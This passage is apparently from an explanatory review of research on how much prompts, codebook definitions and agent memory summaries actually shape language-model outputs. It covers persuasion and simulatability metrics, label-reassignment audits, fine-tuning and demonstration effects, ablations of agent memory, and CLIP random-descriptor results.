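These measures can give very different results for the same text, as another invented example shows. A company has a model label 100 customer emails "urgent" or "routine". The prompt names the two labels and then gives three rules. An email that mentions an injury is urgent, an email from a wholesale customer is urgent, and in all other cases the model should judge how serious the problem is. The outsider in this example is a new employee.

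| Emails | Number | Labels that change when the rules are scrambled | Employee's correct predictions without the rules | Employee's correct predictions with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention an injury | 20 | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| Minor questions from wholesale customers | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Everything else | 70 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 65 | 80 |

When the company removes the whole prompt, the model starts writing replies to the customers, so all 100 outputs change. The text therefore accounts for 100, 10 or 80 of the labels, depending on the test. The first two rules determine 30 of the labels, but none of the tests gives that number.

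The removal test gives 100 because the prompt also contains the task. If the company had removed only the rules and kept the line naming the labels, the result would have been 10. A result from this test is hard to interpret without knowing exactly what stayed in the prompt.

Scrambling gives 10 because only the rule about wholesale customers changed anything. The model would have labelled the injuries urgent anyway. When a rule and the model's prior knowledge point to the same label, scrambling the rule can't show which of them the model used. Shuffled words can also change a model's answers simply by confusing it, so a fluent but wrong rule is a useful second comparison.

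The employee got 80 with the rules and 65 without them, using ordinary judgement about what is urgent, so the rules added only 15 of the 80. Ten of those came from the wholesale rule. The other five came from the injury rule, because without it the employee would have called small cuts routine. The injury rule made no difference to the model's labels, but the employee still learned something true about the model from it.

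Usable information is closest to a removal test, but Sorensen and colleagues trained a new decoder for the condition without a text and scored its predictions against the correct answers.

### How far a text moves the model

Counting changed outputs misses any change that isn't large enough to alter the top answer. If a rule raises the probability of "urgent" from 5% to 45%, the label stays "routine". Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, developed two scores that use all the probabilities. The persuasion score of a context c, for a question q about some entity (a person or place, for example), is

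ψ(c, q) = Σ_a p(a | c, q) log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

where the sum runs over all possible answers a. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when the context changes nothing. The susceptibility score belongs to the question and is the average of the persuasion scores over many contexts:

χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) ψ(c, q)

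The susceptibility score ranges from zero, when the context makes no difference to the answers, to the total uncertainty in the answers, when the context fully determines them. A low score suggests that the model will tend to give the same answer whatever the prompt contains.

Du and colleagues tested six models from the Pythia family, which are old and small by today's standards but have public training data. They asked about 122 kinds of fact, such as a country's official language, for real and invented entities. With one of the larger models, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds on open questions and 61 on yes-or-no questions. Susceptibility also tended to be lower for entities that appeared more often near their answers in the training data, although the correlation was weak (−0.23). These results suggest that how much of an answer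 a text can account for depends partly on what the text is about. The scores also depend on which contexts the researchers sampled, and for practical reasons they looked only at the first token of each answer.

The persuasion score has another weakness, which Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, set out to fix. It shows how much the probabilities changed but not in which direction. Suppose that a model choosing between "ambiguous" and "the director" gives each a probability of 0.5. One cheat sheet raises "ambiguous" to 0.9 and another lowers it to 0.1. Both have a persuasion score of 0.37, though only one had the intended effect. Nguyen and colleagues pick a target σ, which is the set of probabilities that the context ought to produce, and measure how much closer the context brings the model to it:

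TPS = W( p(· | q), σ ) − W( p(· | c, q), σ )

W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one set of probabilities into another by moving probability between answers. In the simplest version, the targeted persuasion score is the change in the probability of the target answer, so the two cheat sheets score +0.4 and −0.4.

With the targeted score, Nguyen and colleagues also detected an effect that the final answers didn't show. Contradictory information added to a context had more influence at the beginning or end than in the middle. This is a reason to be careful with texts like Honda and colleagues' edited cheat sheet, which recommended common sense in one place and banned it in another, because the position of a rule may matter as well as its wording, and a reader can't tell how much.

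### Who should the outsider be?

Persuasion scores show that a text affects a model, but not whether someone could use the text to predict what the model will do. The prediction test, which researchers call simulatability, measures this. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied the test to explanations that models write for individual answers. The paper points out that an outsider can predict an answer without learning anything useful from the explanation, either by guessing from the input or because the explanation gives the answer away.

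To deal with the first problem, they subtract the outsider's result without the explanation. For the second, they check whether the outsider can predict the answer from the explanation alone, with no input. If so, the explanation "leaks". They work out the average benefit separately for the n₁ leaking explanations and the n₀ others, and then take the mean of the two:

LAS_k = (1/n_k) Σ ( 1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x] ), for k = 0 and k = 1
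LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Here e is the explanation, and 1[ŷ | x, e] equals 1 if the outsider correctly predicts the model's answer ŷ from the input x and the explanation, and 0 otherwise.

The adjustment can reverse a result. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, an outsider predicted 93.7% of one model's answers with the help of its explanations. The adjusted score was −15.8 points, largely because explanations that didn't leak the answer tended to mislead the outsider. Human-written explanations scored +4.3. When Hase and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate explanations, the ratings followed leakage more closely than they followed the adjusted score, which suggests that people like explanations that repeat the answer.

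A summarised prompt is the same for every input, so it can't repeat each answer in this way. The bigger danger is that the outsider already has the model's background knowledge. Hase and colleagues used a trained language model as their outsider because this is cheaper than using people, and many later studies have done the same. The simulator in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* even has the same architecture as the model it predicts. If such a simulator fills gaps in the text with much the same knowledge, the text will appear to account for more of the answer than it would if the outsider were a person.

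Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found strong signs that models fall back on prior knowledge. They tested how well language models, acting as simulators, could predict the outputs of text classifiers. Half of the classifiers' outputs were correct and half were incorrect, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.5. Simulators that had seen only the task description and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they matched at least 40% of the classifiers' mistakes without any explanation. Adding explanations usually made little difference. In one case, one method represented dentists with a concept about scholarship and professors, while a competing method offered "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". The simulator scored 0.712 with both.

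Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_1" didn't solve the problem, because the best "explanation" was then one that revealed which name belonged to which label. Explicitly asking the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score. Poché and colleagues caution that their results don't prove that simulators ignore explanations. The benefit was clearest on a difficult dataset with easily confused emotions.

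A high baseline also leaves little room for improvement. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, adjust for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the new employee and the emails, this is (0.80 − 0.65)/0.35, or 43%. Mayne and colleagues asked 18 models to explain their answers to questions about patients, employees and moral dilemmas. Five models, some of them among the 18, then predicted the answers to slightly different questions. The explanations closed 11–37% of the gap, but 5–15% of them were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong.

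Mayne and colleagues' way of choosing new questions would need to change for summarised prompts. They avoid questions that depend too much on what the model knows about the world. In an example they give from earlier research, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether the model would say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, one has to know what weight it would give for a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues reasonably leave out such questions because they want to test the model's stated reasoning. A test for fallback should include these questions, because the model has to answer them using something that the prompt doesn't contain.

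Human outsiders may also give their own answer instead of the model's. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a study whose participants were explicitly told not to do this. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases in which the model was wrong, since an outsider can't predict the model's answer in those cases just by knowing the correct one. For the cheat sheet, this would mean collecting the sentences on which GPT-4.1 picked a person when the correct answer was "ambiguous", and checking whether people who have read the sheet predict those mistakes better than people who haven't.

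## Experiments that give familiar labels new definitions

In the customer email example, the model labelled injuries "urgent" with or without the rule about injuries, so changing that rule couldn't show whether the model had used it. Most written definitions have the same problem. A researcher who wants a model to find news reports of protests supplies the label "PROTEST", a definition of a protest and perhaps some labelled examples. For most reports, each of these leads to the same answer as what the model learned about protests in training, so high accuracy can't show whether the model used the definition.

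One way around this is to make the prompt's definition conflict with the model's prior knowledge of the label. If the prompt puts the definition of a protest under the label "MARCH", a model that follows the definition has to label a report of a protest "MARCH". The model's definition adherence is the share of its answers that follow the supplied definition in such conflicts.

### What a codebook adds to a word

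Most of these experiments use codebooks, in which social scientists set out categories and the rules for sorting texts into them. An entry usually has a label, a definition and notes on what does and doesn't count. An expert-written codebook serves the same purpose in a prompt as a model-written cheat sheet. Researchers also rely on the codebook to describe their results, since they report having measured what it defines.

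*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) explains why this matters by distinguishing a background concept, the broad range of things people mean by a word such as "riot", from a defined concept, the narrower version that a particular project measures. In the codebook for BFRS, a dataset on political violence in Pakistan, a riot can be a clash between two large groups, but neither can be a state force. If an angry mob beats up police officers during a raid on a gambling den, most English speakers would probably call it a riot, but the codebook classifies it as a "violent political demonstration". CAMEO, another well-known codebook, puts both kinds of event in a single category. Two projects can therefore correctly count different numbers of riots in the same newspapers, but a model that falls back on the background concept will tend to give both projects the same total.

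Halterman and Keith devised seven tests of whether a model uses the codebook. Four of them need no correct answers:

- whether the model returns only labels from the codebook
- whether it can name the label of a definition copied from the codebook
- whether it can do the same for a copied example
- whether its answers stay the same when the entries appear in a different order

The remaining tests need texts that people have already labelled. In one, the researchers add a note to a label's entry saying that it doesn't apply to documents about elephants, and add a sentence about elephants to the document. The model should reject the label only when both additions are present. Another test replaces labels such as "RIOT" with generic names such as "LABEL_1", and the last swaps the labels' definitions.

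Halterman and Keith tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Three did well on the tests of permitted labels and copied text, so they could evidently find an entry in the codebook. But all four changed some answers when the order changed. The two models that went on to the later tests did poorly with the elephants, and did worse with generic or swapped labels than with the normal ones. One of them, Mistral-7B, answered "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE)" for a sentence supporting education funding, although the welfare entry contains the sentence "This category excludes education." After Halterman and Keith cut the BFRS codebook down to labels and definitions, Mistral-7B scored higher when they deleted the definitions too.

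The drop with generic labels is hard to interpret by itself. A good label carries information that a short definition may lack, so a careful human coder might also do worse without it. A low score with swapped labels is more informative, but it shows only that the model didn't follow the new definitions, not what it did instead.

### Moving every definition to another label

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, designed an audit that does record this. They used three datasets prepared by Halterman and Keith. CCC contains news reports of protest events in the United States, BFRS contains reports of violence in Pakistan, and Manifesto contains sentences from party platforms, sorted by policy.

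The original codebook pairs each label ℓ_j with a definition d_j. The audit leaves every definition as it is and moves it to a different label:

(ℓ_j, d_j) → (ℓ_π(j), d_j), where π(j) ≠ j for every j

Here π is the reassignment, and the condition means that no definition keeps its old label. If human coders put a text in category j, the answer is ℓ_j under the original meaning of the labels and ℓ_π(j) under the new codebook.

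Suppose that three entries of the BFRS codebook change places like this:

| Label in the prompt | Definition that now follows it |
|---|---|
| RIOT | An attempt by a non-state group to kill a particular person |
| VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION | A violent clash between large groups |
| ASSASSINATION | A crowd that gathers over a political event and becomes violent |

The model receives an invented report that gunmen shot a local party leader on his way home. The codebook's definition for this kind of event appears under "RIOT", so someone applying the codebook would answer "RIOT". The audit counts that answer as following the definition and "ASSASSINATION" as keeping the original meaning. It counts "VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION" as another label, and "murder" as no valid label because that word isn't a label in the codebook.

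In a similar test, reported in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) moved the definition of a threat to the label "AID". One sentence said that North Korea had threatened to shell a Christmas tree. The correct answer under the new codebook was "AID", but the model answered "THREATEN".

Mishra and colleagues ran their audit on Mistral-7B with ten different reassignments and 1,000 texts from each dataset. These are the average shares of its answers:

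| Dataset | Labels | Followed the definition | Kept the original meaning | Another label | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | 8 | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% |
| BFRS | 12 | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% |
| Manifesto | 49 | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% |

Even the low figures for definition adherence include some matches that occurred by chance. On BFRS, about 78% of the answers were valid labels other than the original one. If the definitions had had no effect on these answers, a random reassignment would still have matched about one in eleven of them, or 7% of all answers. The same calculation gives about 6% for CCC and 1% for Manifesto. The definitions therefore seem to have guided only about two to six answers in every hundred.

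That doesn't mean the model ignored the definitions the rest of the time. With the normal codebook, Mistral-7B scored about 0.55 on BFRS (weighted F1, an average over the categories that gives more weight to common ones). With the reassigned codebook, it gave the original label for only 21% of the texts. The two measures differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that moving the definitions changed many answers, mostly to labels that fitted neither the old meaning nor the new one. A reader would have predicted those answers wrongly whether they expected the model to follow the text or to fall back on the usual meanings.

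On CCC, by contrast, Mistral-7B scored almost the same on the test set with the full codebook (0.658) as with only a list of labels (0.665). CCC's labels are everyday words such as "rally" and "march", and the definitions apparently added little to the model's existing associations with them.

A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, did somewhat better in a smaller test with 200 texts and one reassignment. It followed the definition for 24.5% of texts on both CCC and BFRS, and kept the original meaning for 57.0% on CCC and 45.0% on BFRS. On Manifesto it never followed the definition and kept the original meaning for 49.5% of texts. Because the test used only one reassignment, these figures could have been quite different if the definitions had moved to other labels.

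### Would a person follow such a codebook?

No researcher would label assassinations "RIOT", so a human coder given this codebook might reasonably suspect a printing error. A model that keeps the label's usual meaning could likewise be making a sensible guess about what the researcher wanted. Mishra and colleagues describe their reassignments as a diagnostic test and don't propose them as real categories.

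The strangeness of the task affects some models. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, gave GPT-4 deliberately wrong definitions for a task about whether one sentence follows from another. For example, they defined "contradiction" as a case where the second sentence must be true if the first is true. Unlike the three smaller models, GPT-4 declined to answer. An audit that counts such a reply as invalid would record a failure, even though declining is the most useful reply for many purposes.

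*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) avoids this objection by testing a milder conflict. It asked nine models to find toxic messages, which different projects define differently. Some count only attacks on people's race, religion or gender, while others count any disruptive behaviour in an online game. The models labelled one project's messages using another project's definition. Narrow definitions lowered the share of messages that the models called toxic by 7 to 12 percentage points, and the broadest ones raised it by 9 to 13. The models therefore responded to plausible definitions, even when these were wrong for the dataset.

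The same study also found strong effects of prior knowledge. Casanova and colleagues first ran the models with only the name of the task, then added the correct definition, examples or both. These additions corrected 34.8% of the original errors, but only 20.8% of those a model had made with more than 90% stated confidence. Some of the errors may be faults in the human labels, but these are unlikely to explain most of the difference in correction rates between confident and less confident answers. The models' average stated confidence was between 84% and 91% whichever definition they received, so users could not tell from it that a definition was wrong.

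Casanova and colleagues also asked each model to explain in its own words what makes a message toxic. Within the same task, models whose explanations were closer to the official definition tended to label more messages correctly, with a correlation of 0.41. We would expect this if part of a model's accuracy comes from already having roughly the right concept. But the correlation doesn't establish that cause, because nobody experimentally changed the models' concepts.

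Definitions may matter more where a model has less prior knowledge to draw on. In Mohammadi and colleagues' experiments, adding expert definitions lowered GPT-4's score on the sentence task from 0.86 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its score rose from 0.41 to 0.46 when the task was to sort posts about mental health into aspects of well-being. Both changes are small, and some smaller models showed different patterns.

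### What fine-tuning teaches

One remedy for a model that doesn't follow a codebook is fine-tuning, which means training it further on correctly labelled texts. Halterman and Keith fine-tuned Mistral-7B and raised its weighted F1 on BFRS from 0.53 to 0.82. Every training example included the same codebook, and its definitions never conflicted with the usual meanings of the labels. The model could therefore have improved by learning which texts go with which label, without learning to use the definitions.

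Mishra and colleagues checked this by running their audit before and after fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B separately on each dataset. After fine-tuning, all six versions scored higher with the normal codebook. In the audit, the share of answers that kept the original meaning also rose in all six cases, by between 4.6 points (Llama on Manifesto) and 29.4 points (Mistral on BFRS). Definition adherence fell by 3 to 4 points for both models on CCC, rose by 2 points for Llama on Manifesto, and showed no reliable change in the other three cases. A developer who looked only at the normal scores would probably conclude that fine-tuning had taught the models to apply the codebook.

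Fine-tuning can also teach a model rules that aren't in the codebook. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) discusses a codebook for statements in which politicians claim credit for the outcome of European summits. After several rounds of training, the original coders reached an agreement of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Independent coders who worked from the published codebook reached about 0.43. Tai and Li suggest that the original team may have settled some difficult cases through training and discussion, in ways the published codebook doesn't fully record. A model fine-tuned on that team's labels could learn to settle cases the same way. Its accuracy would rise, but the codebook would explain less of what it does.

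### When examples and definitions disagree

Many prompts contain labelled examples as well as rules, and researchers have disagreed for some years about whether models learn more than the format from these examples. According to Casanova and colleagues, Min and colleagues (2022) found that models often rely on the format and the set of possible labels, and much less on which label goes with which text. The reversed-label experiments by Wei and colleagues (2023), described earlier, suggest that large models do learn from how labels are paired with texts.

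Mishra and colleagues studied the effect of adding demonstrations to a prompt that contains a codebook. For each new text, their system retrieved the most similar texts from the training data and put them in the prompt with their labels, using 8 for Manifesto, 10 for CCC and 20 for BFRS. This raised Mistral-7B's weighted F1 on the test set from 0.548 to 0.774 on BFRS and from 0.404 to 0.551 on Manifesto. The gain on CCC was much smaller. With demonstrations in the prompt, the codebook did not improve the BFRS and Manifesto scores, since Mistral-7B scored 0.778 on BFRS and 0.555 on Manifesto with the demonstrations alone.

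Much of that gain didn't require a language model. Mishra and colleagues also took the most common label among the retrieved texts and used it as the answer, a method known as nearest-neighbour voting. It scored 0.760 on BFRS and 0.515 on Manifesto. For Manifesto, the share of the gain that voting recovers is

(0.515 − 0.404) / (0.551 − 0.404) ≈ 75%

The figure is 93% for BFRS, and 74% and 88% on a second set of texts. A method with no access to the definitions can therefore achieve most of the improvement, so the improvement is poor evidence that the model had started to apply them. These results don't prove that the model was also counting labels.

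To test whether the labels on the demonstrations mattered, the researchers swapped two labels and kept the texts the same. On BFRS, the swapped labels were "ASSASSINATION" and "TERRORISM". When the prompt contained only demonstrations, Mistral-7B changed its answer from one of these labels to the other on 70% of the texts it had previously given either label. When the prompt also included the original codebook, it still did so on 65%. The codebook had far more effect on Llama-3.3-70B's answers on Manifesto, where it cut switching from 71% to 9%. But the prompts without a codebook also lacked a list of the permitted labels, so the definitions may not account for the whole difference.

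The demonstrations had their largest effect when every definition moved to a new label. While the demonstrations kept their old labels, Mistral-7B scored between 0.021 and 0.025 against the new codebook. When the researchers relabelled the demonstrations to match the new definitions, it scored between 0.485 and 0.704, so the model could clearly produce the new labels. But because the demonstrations and definitions now agreed, we again cannot tell from accuracy whether the demonstrations helped the model follow the definitions or the model simply followed the demonstrations.

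Mishra and colleagues note that a match with the original label can't show by itself whether the model relied on the label's familiar meaning, the demonstrations or something else. In one test, they swapped two definitions but kept the original pairing in the demonstrations. They then repeated the test with neutral identifiers in place of the familiar labels. On CCC, where the two labels were "PROTEST" and "RALLY", this raised Mistral-7B's score against the new codebook from 0.221 to 0.480 and Llama-3.3-70B's from 0.279 to 0.454. On BFRS the scores rose by only about 0.03. Familiar words therefore seem to explain a good part of the resistance to the new definitions on CCC but not much of it on BFRS.

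### A better codebook in a different order

He and colleagues began by asking whether models would do better with a clearer codebook. The models had to label what one political actor does to another, using 15 categories with fine distinctions that few people would fully guess from the labels. For example, when an activist announces a hunger strike against the security forces, the correct label is "THREATEN". When he carries it out, the label is "PROTEST", and when he ends it after negotiations, it is "YIELD".

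The researchers compared three prompts on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With only the labels, the average macro-F1 was 0.457. Short definitions raised it to 0.574. It rose to 0.633 with an enriched codebook, which added worked examples, rules about whether an action was planned or completed, and notes on easily confused categories. The enriched version was best for all four models. This is good evidence that the codebook affected the answers, because the model and the texts stayed the same.

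They then reversed the order of the entries in the enriched codebook, kept their wording the same, and ran it on 312 examples. This changed 21.2% of the answers, but accuracy only rose from 0.619 to 0.625 because about as many answers became right as became wrong. With the short definitions, reversing the order changed 25.5% of answers.

This test shows that something a reader would consider irrelevant can change which answer the model gives. Someone who explained an answer by pointing to the relevant rule could point to the same rule in the reversed codebook, where the model might answer differently. The objection about unnatural codebooks doesn't apply, because the test has no strange labels and no conflict between a word and its definition. However, the test doesn't show that the models fell back on prior knowledge.

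He and colleagues also tried generic and swapped labels. With generic labels, the short definitions scored 0.566, the enriched codebook 0.519, and a version with step-by-step reasoning 0.625. These scores aren't far below the models' normal accuracy of 0.612 to 0.642, although the measure is slightly different. With swapped labels, no method scored above 0.191. Taken at face value, these results mean the models could use definitions when the label had no meaning of its own, but not when it already meant something else.

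However, the researchers acknowledge that they changed only the label at the head of each entry and left the old labels elsewhere in the prompts. The instructions for the enriched codebook still said that sending peacekeepers counts as "AID", and some definitions referred to other categories by their old labels. In the swapped version, the prompt therefore contradicted itself. A model that obeyed the instructions could take the old label from the prompt and score zero for it. He and colleagues conclude that these two tests can't isolate the effect of familiar meanings.

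The BFRS part of Mishra and colleagues' audit probably has a similar weakness. In Halterman and Keith's version of that codebook, a note on one example begins "This is an ASSASSINATION because". Mishra and colleagues moved each definition to another label along with its notes and examples, without changing their wording, so a note like this would have ended up under a label it contradicts. Their results on CCC should be less affected, because that codebook has no such examples.

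### Newer and larger models

The audits that reassigned labels across a whole codebook used open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the most detailed results come from Mistral-7B, which was already old by 2026. The audits' percentages aren't reliable estimates for current frontier models.

Newer models may do better. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three doctoral students and 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, label the same texts from 14 political science studies. On the seven studies where people agreed with each other most, agreement among the students averaged 0.61, and agreement with the students was between 0.47 and 0.64 for every model except Mistral-7B.

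Nakamura and colleagues also rewrote the codebook for one study, with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 with the new version, but two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse than with the original. The poor result in Mishra and colleagues' audit may therefore come partly from a small model's difficulty with long, detailed instructions.

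High agreement with people doesn't show that the models followed the definitions. The students and the models may share the same background concept and so agree even if neither used the codebook much. Rewriting the codebook is a more informative test because it is an intervention, and the recent models' answers moved closer to those of people who had read the same revision. However, the definitions didn't conflict with the usual meanings of the labels, so the test can't show what the models would do if they did.

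Contracts and technical manuals often give ordinary words special meanings, and a person who quotes a sentence from one may leave out the definition. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) is a closer test of the conflict between a word's usual and special meanings. It tested three recent models, GPT-6-astra, GPT-5.6-terra and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on questions about such sentences. Without the definition, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave wrong answers to 44% of questions about redefined common words, compared with 15% for words in their usual meaning. This is a very simple form of fallback, because nothing in the sentence shows that the word has a special meaning. When the researchers supplied the definition, the model's accuracy on all questions, including those about invented words, rose from 70% to 97%.

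That is far better than any result in the codebook audits, and it suggests that a recent model can usually apply a definition it has just received. But the task is also much easier, because the model has to apply only one definition to one word, whereas the Manifesto audit gives it 49 definitions for 49 familiar labels at once.

Even for single words, some definitions are harder to follow than others. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), one prompt redefines "doctor" so that the correct continuation is "forest", while the usual meaning favours "hospital". A stronger ordinary preference for the familiar word was associated with more interference in three families of word pairs, but not in pairs of opposites. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) found that a single sentence after a redefinition could preserve, weaken or reverse its effect,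 even though the redefinition was still in the prompt.

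## Removing and corrupting the summaries that agents are given

The codebook experiments tested texts that people had written for a single kind of judgement. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for instance by searching a website, reading the results and choosing what to click next. Many agents keep notes on their past attempts and receive them in the prompt when a similar task comes up. Their weights don't change between attempts, so reading the notes seems a natural way to find out what an agent has learned.

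Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested whether agents depend on the summaries they are given. They deleted or corrupted the summaries, reran the agents and measured how often they still succeeded.

### Records and lessons

The notes come in two forms. Raw experience is the full record of an attempt, with everything the agent saw and did. Condensed experience is a short lesson drawn from one or more attempts, such as a reminder to look up a person's exact name when search results are ambiguous. Lessons are a kind of summarised prompt, and they are much easier to read than the records. Zhao and colleagues write the agent's output y as

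y = π_θ([x; M_raw(x); M_cond(x)])

where x is the new task, M_raw(x) and M_cond(x) are the records and lessons retrieved for it, and π_θ is a model with fixed weights θ. Their experiments change the records or the lessons and leave the rest of the formula alone.

They tested four existing systems:

- ExpeL practises on a set of tasks in advance and retries those it fails. It writes lessons from its successes and failures, and also keeps the records of its successes. For a new task, it receives the lessons and the most similar successful records. Its memory doesn't grow after the practice phase.
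- Dynamic Cheatsheet, which is unrelated to Honda and colleagues' method, revises its notes as it works. After each task it keeps heuristics, partial solutions and bits of code that look useful, and changes or drops the rest. It also receives its three most similar earlier questions, with the answers it gave.
- ReasoningBank, which Ouyang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *ReasoningBank*, supplies only lessons. A language model judges whether each attempt succeeded, and the system writes a title, a one-sentence description and up to five sentences of advice. The agent receives the three most relevant items.
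- G-Memory serves a team of agents that share one memory. The team receives lessons, records of its own earlier work, and example records that people prepared beforehand.

The experiments covered ten models and nine benchmarks, including household tasks in a text simulation, web browsing, mathematics and factual questions. Zhao and colleagues' conference version covers 13 models and reaches the same conclusion. *Ingest* (2026), a set of reading notes on the study, lists the added models as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the detailed results come from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Qwen3 family, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

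### Six ways to change the notes

Removing the notes also removes the heading that introduces them, so Zhao and colleagues added several changes that keep the heading and layout, for the same reason one would scramble the rules in a prompt instead of deleting them. In their example, the agent has to find out why a Russian grand duke's wife died, and the retrieved record is about which of two men died first.

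| Change | Records | Lessons |
|---|---|---|
| None | Two searches, one for each man, then the correct answer | When results are ambiguous, look up the exact name |
| Empty | The heading with nothing below it | The heading with nothing below it |
| Shuffle | The confirmation that the answer is correct comes before the searches | Not used |
| Irrelevant | A question about a birthplace, searches for two mathematicians, and the answer "yes" | "Art expresses human creativity and emotion." |
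| Corrupt | Not used | The same advice, with error markers in place of some words |
| Filler | Not used | Symbols such as "$$$ ###" |

The six changes, counting the removal of the whole section, aren't equally severe. The corrupted lesson still clearly recommends looking up the exact name, so even an agent that relied on it might carry on as before. The remark about art is useless but harmless. The irrelevant record is an example of doing the job badly, since neither its searches nor its answer relates to the question. An agent that uses both kinds of text equally could easily do worse with the irrelevant record than with the remark about art.

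### Agents need the records more than the lessons

With ExpeL and GPT-4o, removing the records substantially reduced performance on most tasks, while removing or corrupting the lessons usually made little difference. The pattern was much the same with Dynamic Cheatsheet and with six Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The larger Qwen3 models succeeded more often but did not depend more on their lessons.

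The clearest numbers come from G-Memory with the largest Qwen3 model, which has 235 billion parameters, on ALFWorld. This is the benchmark of household tasks, such as heating something and putting it away. Zhao and colleagues used 134 tasks, so the success rates convert into whole tasks:

| What changed | Success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.4% | 105 |
| The team's own records emptied | 71.6% | 96 |
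| The prepared records replaced with irrelevant ones | 47.8% | 64 |
| The lessons replaced with symbols | 77.6% | 104 |

The team completed one fewer task out of 105 when every lesson was replaced with symbols, and 41 fewer when the prepared records were replaced. The second drop is far too large to attribute to chance, although some of it may come from copying bad examples.

The biggest loss came from tampering with examples that people had prepared. Emptying the team's own records of what the agents had learned reduced the number of completed tasks by nine. Tampering and emptying are different changes, so the losses aren't strictly comparable, but they are better evidence that agents need good worked examples than that they learn a great deal from their own past.

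The gap between records and lessons did not appear in every case. On difficult science and engineering questions, Dynamic Cheatsheet was about as sensitive to changes in the lessons as to changes in the records. In G-Memory, damaging the records mattered less for checking factual claims than for household tasks.

### Lessons that work as well when they are gibberish

One possible explanation is that agents prefer full records to lessons when they have both, but would use the lessons if they had nothing else. ReasoningBank can test this because its agent never receives full records. Zhao and colleagues ran it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 584 tasks from WebArena, a set of realistic websites. The tasks involved a shop, the shop's management system, a forum and a map.

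Success fell on all four sites when the lessons were removed entirely, so the lessons seem to help. Even if they had no effect, success would fall on all four sites about one time in sixteen, but the result fits Google Research's *ReasoningBank* announcement, which reports a gain of 8.3 points on WebArena over an agent without memory.

But when Zhao and colleagues kept the heading and replaced the lessons with irrelevant sentences or meaningless symbols, success hardly fell and sometimes rose slightly. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B gave similar results.

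Some invented numbers show why this is a problem for anyone who reads the lessons as an explanation. Suppose the agent completes 40% of tasks without lessons, 48% with real lessons and 47% with symbols. The share of the benefit that depends on the content of the lessons is

(48 − 47) / (48 − 40) = 1/8

The agent improves nearly as much when a row of dollar signs replaces the lessons, so their advice can't be the reason for most of the improvement from 40% to 48%. A developer who compared only those two scores would correctly conclude that the lessons work. But the developer might then read one of them, such as a reminder to search for exact product names, and mistakenly conclude that the agent improved mainly because it now searches for exact names.

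Zhao and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text or its style. The heading alone might matter, since in the illustration it introduces what follows as experience from a similar task that the agent should use. This might make an agent more persistent or more careful in its checking. The extra text might also affect how the model processes everything after it, regardless of what the text means. These are guesses, which one could test by running the agent several times with the heading alone, with the symbols alone, and with an ordinary paragraph that isn't presented as experience.

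### Waffles with random words

Image classification had a very similar surprise three years earlier. CLIP is a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. To classify a photo, it compares the photo with a sentence for each possible category and picks the best match. Other researchers had improved it by asking GPT-3 for visual descriptions, such as "a round shape" for a waffle, and averaging the match over all the descriptions of a category:

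score(image, category) = (1/n) Σ match(image, category name + description)

This seemed to make the classifier easier to interpret too, because one could see which descriptions matched the picture. But Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, noticed that some of the descriptions were odd. The ones for Peking duck, in a dataset of food, included webbed feet. They tried replacing GPT-3's descriptions with random words and characters, such as "foot loud" and "jmhj". These are the average accuracies over eight datasets with one version of CLIP:

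| Text added to the category name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34% |
| GPT-3's descriptions | 58.56% |
| Randomly chosen GPT-3 descriptions, the same for every category | 58.16% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |

Random text gave the whole improvement. With two other versions of CLIP, it came within 0.2 and 0.6 points of GPT-3's descriptions.

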